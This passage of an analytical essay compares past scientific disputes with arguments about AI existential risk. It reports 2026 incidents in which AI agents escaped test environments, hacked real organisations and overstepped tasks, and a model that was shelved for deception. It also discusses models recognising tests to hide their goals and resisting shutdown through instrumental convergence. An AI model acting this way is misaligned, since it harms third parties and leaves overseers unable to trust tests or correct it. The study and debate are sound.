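| Credence in the conclusion | Very good for exact multiples (0.0004). Very bad for any simple relation (0.90). | Very good for the waves (0.0025) and for Weber's detection (0.0004). | Very bad for drift (0.81), though 0.1 was defensible for some. Very good for the pole-flight force (0.0001). |
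| Decision about further work | Good. Chemists went on measuring, and had no adequate test for atoms of unequal weight. | Good. Physicists stopped copying Weber's bars and built better detectors. | Poor where geologists thought the question not worth anyone's time. Good where they kept collecting evidence. |
| Conduct | Mostly good. Berzelius was harsh to Thomson. | Mostly good. Weber's later defence went largely unanswered. | Uneven, from personal attacks to careful partial agreement. |

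## AI risk arguments whose conclusions may outrun their premises

Nobody can yet say whether the people who reject the claim that advanced AI may wipe out humanity are right, because the claim is about the future. But the dispute already resembles the one over continental drift. Some critics find a flaw in the argument and call the conclusion absurd, and some supporters are so sure of the conclusion that they no longer check the argument.

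### The standard argument

Katja Grace, who works at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, doubts the argument for existential risk from AI but gives one of the clearest statements of it. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out three premises, then lists the holes she sees in them. She uses "superhuman" to mean somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

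- Any given superhuman AI system will probably be goal-directed, meaning that it acts to bring about particular outcomes.
- The outcomes these systems aim at will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe.
- If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because people will be unable to stop them.

Supporters of the first premise expect companies to build goal-directed systems because such systems are useful, and think training may also produce them by accident. For the second, they argue that nobody knows how to write down what people want or give a system exactly the goals its makers intended. For the third, they expect AI either to become overwhelmingly capable very quickly or to accumulate money and influence until people no longer control the future.

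Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, explain how these premises are supposed to lead to disaster. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat, and someone who gives an AI system a goal may likewise leave out something vital. Almost any goal also gives a system reason to protect itself, gather resources and keep its goal unchanged, since these help it succeed. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. The system will therefore tend to resist when people notice the mistake and try to switch it off. If it has also improved its own intelligence many times over, which I. J. Good described in 1965 as an intelligence explosion, its resistance will succeed.

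Swoboda and colleagues separate this from a second route to extinction, in which people use AI to make weapons. In 2022 researchers showed that a system for designing medicines could easily generate thousands of possible chemical weapons. This route does not depend on an AI system's goals, so AI could cause a catastrophe even if all three of Grace's premises were false.

### Grace's gaps

Grace doubts that "goal-directed" means the same thing throughout the argument. A perfect maximiser, which always does whatever best serves its goal, would have reason to seize every resource it could. But a system can work towards a goal without being a maximiser. She imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy the house reliably without ever looking for a new way to do it. She calls such systems weak pseudo-agents, and thinks the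 market may favour them over maximisers, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

Some theorists reply that a system with inconsistent preferences has reason to make them consistent, and so to become more like a maximiser. Grace's counterexample is an entity that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and corrects this by valuing them equally, but its preferences are still circular.

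On the second premise, Grace points out that people's values differ, so some distance between an AI system's values and one's own must be tolerable, and the question is how much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the argument's best-known advocates, had claimed that human value is fragile. For example, if someone left boredom out of an AI system's goals, its ideal future might consist of one pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace answers that a face without a nose is also ruined, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. People forget components when they write a list from memory, whereas a system that learns from examples is more likely to get everything slightly wrong.

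She allows one large exception. Training might produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the goals its makers want. Its real goals could then be almost anything, and its good behaviour would not be reassuring.

On the third premise, Grace argues that humans owe their power to society more than to individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest of them, working on it. So a system somewhat smarter than one person should not be expected to outdo a civilisation. It would also face people who have AI tools of their own and who may refuse to give it property, wages or trust. Having a goal does not make conquest worthwhile either; Grace wants romance, for example, but doubts that taking over the universe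 is the best way to get it.

She also reruns the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals, their goals differ from humanity's, and they can do far more than any individual, but few people expect them to end the world. One can reply that corporations consist of people who can rein them in. Grace answers that the original argument then depends on this difference and should include it.

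Grace concludes that AI is a reasonable thing to worry about, but she does not see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. She describes her points as gaps in the argument rather than refutations, and some have narrowed since 2022. She thought customers might mostly want systems that turn one input into one output, as image generators do, but companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. She had also noted that the total amount of AI labour matters, and a million copies of a system could do far more than one von Neumann.

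Some invented credences illustrate how such gaps affect the argument. Suppose someone gives the first premise a probability of 0.7, the second 0.4 if the first is true, and the third 0.4 if both are. The chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.11. If Grace's points persuade this person to halve the second figure, the result is about 0.06. A 6% chance of extinction would still be an extraordinary risk, and the danger from weapons would add to it.

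### An ambiguity about intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a more radical criticism in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022). The second premise rests partly on the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon think this is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at reaching given goals. But the claim that AI will surpass people and escape their control requires general intelligence, and a generally intelligent system could also reflect on whether its goals were worth having. They conclude that the argument fails as it stands, because it either uses "intelligence" in two senses and is invalid, or uses it in one sense throughout and has a false premise.

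They admit that a different argument might succeed, and that merely instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. So they reject an evidence claim and leave the conclusion open. Defenders can reply that instrumental intelligence is enough, since a system that plans, writes software and persuades better than any human could overpower people without ever reflecting on its goals. This seems a good reply, though it makes the argument depend more on the third premise.

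### Two kinds of defence

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defended the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They stress that engineers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system is aiming at. They compare this to evolution, which shaped humans to eat energy-rich food, but humans went on to invent calorie-free sweeteners. On their view, the link between an AI system's training and its goals will be similarly unpredictable, and those goals will almost certainly leave no room for people.

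They also argue that safety methods have to work the first time, because engineers can test them only on systems too weak to take over and then have to rely on them for a system that could. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that this argument depends on a sudden jump in capability, which the book does not do enough to establish. If AI improves gradually, people can learn from the failures of each generation before they build the next. Whether to expect a jump is probably the main point of disagreement, because people who expect one will see little value in evidence from today's systems, which those who expect gradual progress will consider the best available.

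Swoboda and colleagues defend the argument indirectly by examining reasons people give for not worrying about extinction. One is that talking about it distracts from harm that AI already does, such as spreading misinformation. They find the evidence for this weak. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT more likely caused both the investment and the worry. More money could also pay for work on both present and future harms.

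Even a sound version of the distraction argument would concern only how much attention the risk deserves, not how large the risk is. A critic who says that the danger is speculative and that discussing it helps technology companies is making two separate claims, and evidence for the second does not support the first.

### What has happened since

In 2022, supporters of the argument mostly had to assume that capable AI systems would do harmful things their makers had not asked for. By late 2026 there were examples. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #79*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, how agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after communicating and collaborating.

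Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked this back.

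The letter made a reasonable point about what the four cases could show. A model that believed it was in a simulation might have broken in because it thought that was the exercise, so the break-ins were nearly as likely from a model with harmless goals as from one with harmful ones. But misconfiguration explains only how the model reached the internet, and it cannot explain a fifth incident, at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately turned internet access on. They asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

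That is good evidence that a capable model will sometimes overstep its instructions. It is weaker evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere, because the testers had turned off the safeguards that ordinary users get and had asked for a break-in of some kind. It is weaker still as evidence of a long-term goal, because a system that goes too far to finish a task fits Grace's description of a pseudo-agent at least as well as it fits a maximiser.

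In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. This supports the second premise's claim that developers cannot reliably give a system the goals they want, even with their best methods. But the tests caught the problem and the company acted on it, which is some evidence against the third premise, at least for models of this strength.

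Evidence is also accumulating on whether AI can speed up its own development, which the intelligence explosion requires. Anthropic gave unusual access to its internal data to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't check the grounds for this finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Even if AI speeds up research, it might do so gradually, as other technologies have.

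### Safe because weak

Developers also argue that their models are safe, and their conclusions can outrun their premises too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models with goals their makers did not intend, is low. The company's previous report rated it "very low", as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes.

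METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of the safeguards or training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could veto the review but redacted nothing. A year earlier, in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of its limited capabilities.

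The developer and the reviewer share a conclusion but disagree about why it is true, and the reason determines how long it will stay true. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous goals that the tests missed, and a 1% chance that such a model could carry out a catastrophe. The risk is 1 in 2,000. If the next model is far more capable and the second figure rises to 50%, the risk is 1 in 40. Someone who thought the safeguards kept the earlier risk low would see no reason to worry, because the tests and the training have not changed.

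Anthropic's report does rely partly on models being weak. Its first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and gives four reasons, including experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests. Each reason alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger verdict comes from combining them. Wegener combined his four longitude comparisons in Greenland in the same way, and they turned out to share measurements. If models can recognise tests, both the current test results and the good record of earlier models are less reassuring than they look. The report lists this among its limitations.

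Sceptics outside the companies have argued more openly that AI's limits keep it from being dangerous. Some of those limits have not lasted. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The March scores were correct, as was Stas's figure for chlorine, but anyone who took them as a sign of a lasting limit was proved wrong within eight months.

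The sceptics' error removes one reason for dismissing the risk argument but does not establish it, because a high score on a reasoning test is not evidence that a system has bad goals. Such reasons may become harder to assess, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.

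### Prout and the single-minded machine

Prout's followers had noticed a real pattern, and Stas refuted their explanation with the help of an unstated assumption that all chlorine atoms weigh the same. In the AI argument, the sound pattern is instrumental convergence. It is hard to think of an ambitious goal that more resources would not serve. But the argument often rests on the unstated assumption that a system which pursues a goal will pursue it single-mindedly. Grace's distinction between maximisers and pseudo-agents shows that "goal-directed" covers systems that differ in an important respect, much as the discovery of isotopes showed that "chlorine" covers atoms of different weights.

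The two cases differ in two ways. Dropping Stas's unlisted assumption helped the dissenter because the critics had relied on it, but dropping the assumption about single-minded pursuit weakens the proponents' own case. Also, chlorine atoms stayed the same while chemists argued about them, whereas companies are making their products more goal-directed, so an assumption that was false of the systems of 2022 may become true.

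### Weber and the test that the model can recognise

Weber's striking detections came from his method of analysis. Critics of the AI incidents can ask whether the tests likewise produced those incidents. The best evidence that they did is how rarely similar incidents appeared elsewhere. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude's review of those found the same four incidents and no others that were similar or worse. All four came from tests built by a single partner.

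That was a thorough search for one kind of event, so finding nothing more is some evidence that there were no others of that kind. But the company's first search missed the records that contained the fourth case, and a Claude model that reviews other Claude models may share their blind spots.

Weber's bars had detected no gravitational waves, whereas the AI break-ins did happen, to real victims, and only their interpretation is in doubt. The null results of Weber's critics are a better parallel. They depended on artificial pulses acting on a bar as real waves would, and an alignment test similarly depends on a model behaving in the test as it would in use. METR (2026), in its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the concern that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results.

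Suppose we assign a 20% probability to a model having dangerous hidden goals, and that a test exposes 80% of such models and harmless models always pass. If the model passes, the probability falls to about 5%. But if half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, the test exposes only 40% of them, and a pass lowers the probability only to about 13%. This problem is harder than any Weber's critics faced, because gravitational waves can't change to avoid detection.

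### Wegener and the missing mechanism

Critics often ask exactly how an AI system would kill everyone. Proponents usually offer a few scenarios and add that a superior mind would find a better plan than any they can describe. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to predicting that an ice cube in hot water will melt without being able to predict the path of each molecule.

The drift debate partly supports people who argue for AI risk without a detailed account of how AI would cause a catastrophe, because the lack of a known mechanism was only weak evidence against drift. A chess beginner who cannot say how a grandmaster will beat him should still expect to lose. So the lack of a detailed plan is a poor reason to call the risk impossible. Grace's points about society, tools and trust are better objections because they are reasons to think that no plan would easily work, just as Jeffreys's argument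 about the strength of rock was a reason to doubt that continents could move.

But Wegener had coastlines and traces of ice to explain, and there is no comparable record of past takeovers. As Grace remarks, no entity has ever rapidly destroyed the world, so people have not seen it happen as they have seen ice melt.

Rollin Chamberlin's complaint that continental drift was "footloose", or too loosely constrained by facts, is also a fair warning about arguments for AI risk. If a model misbehaves in a test, a proponent can say that it has bad goals, and if it behaves well, that it is hiding them. Either explanation may be true, but the two results cannot both be strong evidence of bad goals. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in 10% of tests, because it usually hides its goals, and a harmless one in 5%, by mistake. Misbehaviour then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of danger, and good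 behaviour has a ratio of 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, which is slight evidence of safety. A proponent who thinks dangerous models hide their goals better than this has to accept that misbehaviour is weaker evidence of danger.

Critics can also learn from the error over Greenland. The Danish survey of 1936 refuted a drift of 20 metres a year but did not rule out the real drift of 2 cm a year. Similarly, if no AI takeover happens by a date that a proponent named, that counts against the proponent's timetable. How much it counts against the risk itself depends on how likely a disaster would have been by then if the risk were real.

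### What the old cases cannot supply

Geologists waited fifty years for the magnetic surveys without serious harm. If the AI argument is right, people may have to act before anyone can settle the question, because by then it could be too late. Some of the people who build these systems now say this. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September over the risk of extinction, and that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown at about the same time.

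A theory can be too improbable to believe and still justify precautions, just as it can justify an experiment. But human extinction would be so bad that almost any probability of it gives a large expected loss, so the same argument would support precautions against dangers predicted by many bad theories. The calculation should also include the chance that a precaution would work and what people would lose if useful technology were delayed.

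Forecasts of AI catastrophe are also harder to score. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to score the sceptics' forecasts. If it doesn't, the proponents' forecasts will score badly, even if their warnings were justified and precautions prevented the catastrophe. Forecasts about smaller things, such as whether a model will pass a given test by a given date, are easier to score, and people on both sides could make more of them.

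The disagreement over the starting credence is probably the hardest to settle. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet and criticises people who picture it as a separate species. Someone who compares AI to electricity may start with a credence of 0.01 in a takeover, and someone who compares it to a new species with 0.5. If both agree that the incidents of 2026 have a likelihood ratio of 3, the first moves to 0.03 and the second to 0.75, which widens the gap between them from 0.49 to 0.72. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and its rivals, and remark that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another.

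### Do such comparisons flatter dissenters?

There is a case for leaving Prout, Weber and Wegener out of the AI debate. Anyone with an unpopular view can claim to be Wegener, and people mostly remember the dissenters who turned out to be right. Grace offers a less encouraging precedent, the twentieth-century "population bomb", which she describes as a compelling abstract argument for a problem that did not arise because reality did not fit the argument well enough.

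It is also unclear who the dissenters are, so sceptics of AI risk could compare themselves to Wegener as easily as proponents could. Swoboda and colleagues name two Nobel laureates, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, among those who have warned of the danger, and find that academic journals have given sceptics little systematic treatment.

This objection is right that the comparisons should not change how likely anyone thinks an AI catastrophe is. They can still help both sides equally well to find mistakes, such as an assumption nobody has listed or a test that would give the same result whether or not the claim is true.

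### Taking the technology and the bottlenecks seriously

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart views of AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. They reject the assumption, made in much of the debate, that people must choose between the two. Many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics take the potential seriously but neglect the obstacles, because they assume superintelligence would overcome them all. People who want to protect existing institutions from change tend to make the opposite mistake.

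Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. They expect AI capabilities to go on improving quickly, but think the speed of the effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years. They want a broad set of defences against AI risk, including but not limited to aligning models, and call society's resilience the most neglected.

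Their argument about obstacles works better for benefits than for harms. A company needs approval to sell a drug, but someone releasing a pathogen does not, and neither would an AI system that had escaped control. Resilience would still help against both, which may be why they make it central.

They also take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously enough to test it. They see a "growing chasm" between open-ended tasks and those where success is easy to verify, on which AI has improved rapidly. In their first experiments, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote. Sceptics have been wrong to rely on this kind of limit before, but Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models, so they should notice if AI overcomes it.

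### What each side owes

Critics of the AI argument should say whether they reject the conclusion, the evidence for it, the proposed mechanism, or further work on the question. Many criticisms that sound alike differ on this. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, for instance, Archer (2026) denies that AIs are going rogue but adds that they still pose risks.

| Critic | What the critic rejects | What this leaves open |
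|---|---|---|
| Grace | The claim that the standard argument makes catastrophe overwhelmingly likely | The conclusion, which she considers a reasonable concern |
| Müller and Cannon | The evidence claim, since they think the premises do not fit together | Whether a different argument succeeds |
| People who call the risk a distraction | Giving the question so much attention | Whether the conclusion is true |
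| Archer | The mechanism, that AI systems are going rogue | Other dangers from AI |
| Kapoor and colleagues | The idea that capability alone will set the pace of change | How capable AI will become, and whether it will automate AI research |

None of the critics in the table has shown that AI will not cause a catastrophe, and most do not try to. Anyone who wants to make that claim needs evidence that would be less likely if the danger were real, such as a long record of capable systems that stayed within their instructions even when they could not tell whether anyone was checking.

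If terrorists used AI to make a pathogen that killed millions, many people would say that those who warned about AI had been right. They would have been right that AI was dangerous, but the disaster would not be evidence that AI systems develop goals of their own or that people cannot stop them. A government that took it as proof might spend its money on the wrong defences. A safe outcome would not vindicate every sceptic either. If developers learn to give their systems good goals after years of expensive work on the problem, a critic who had said there was no problem to solve will have been right about the outcome but wrong about the reason.
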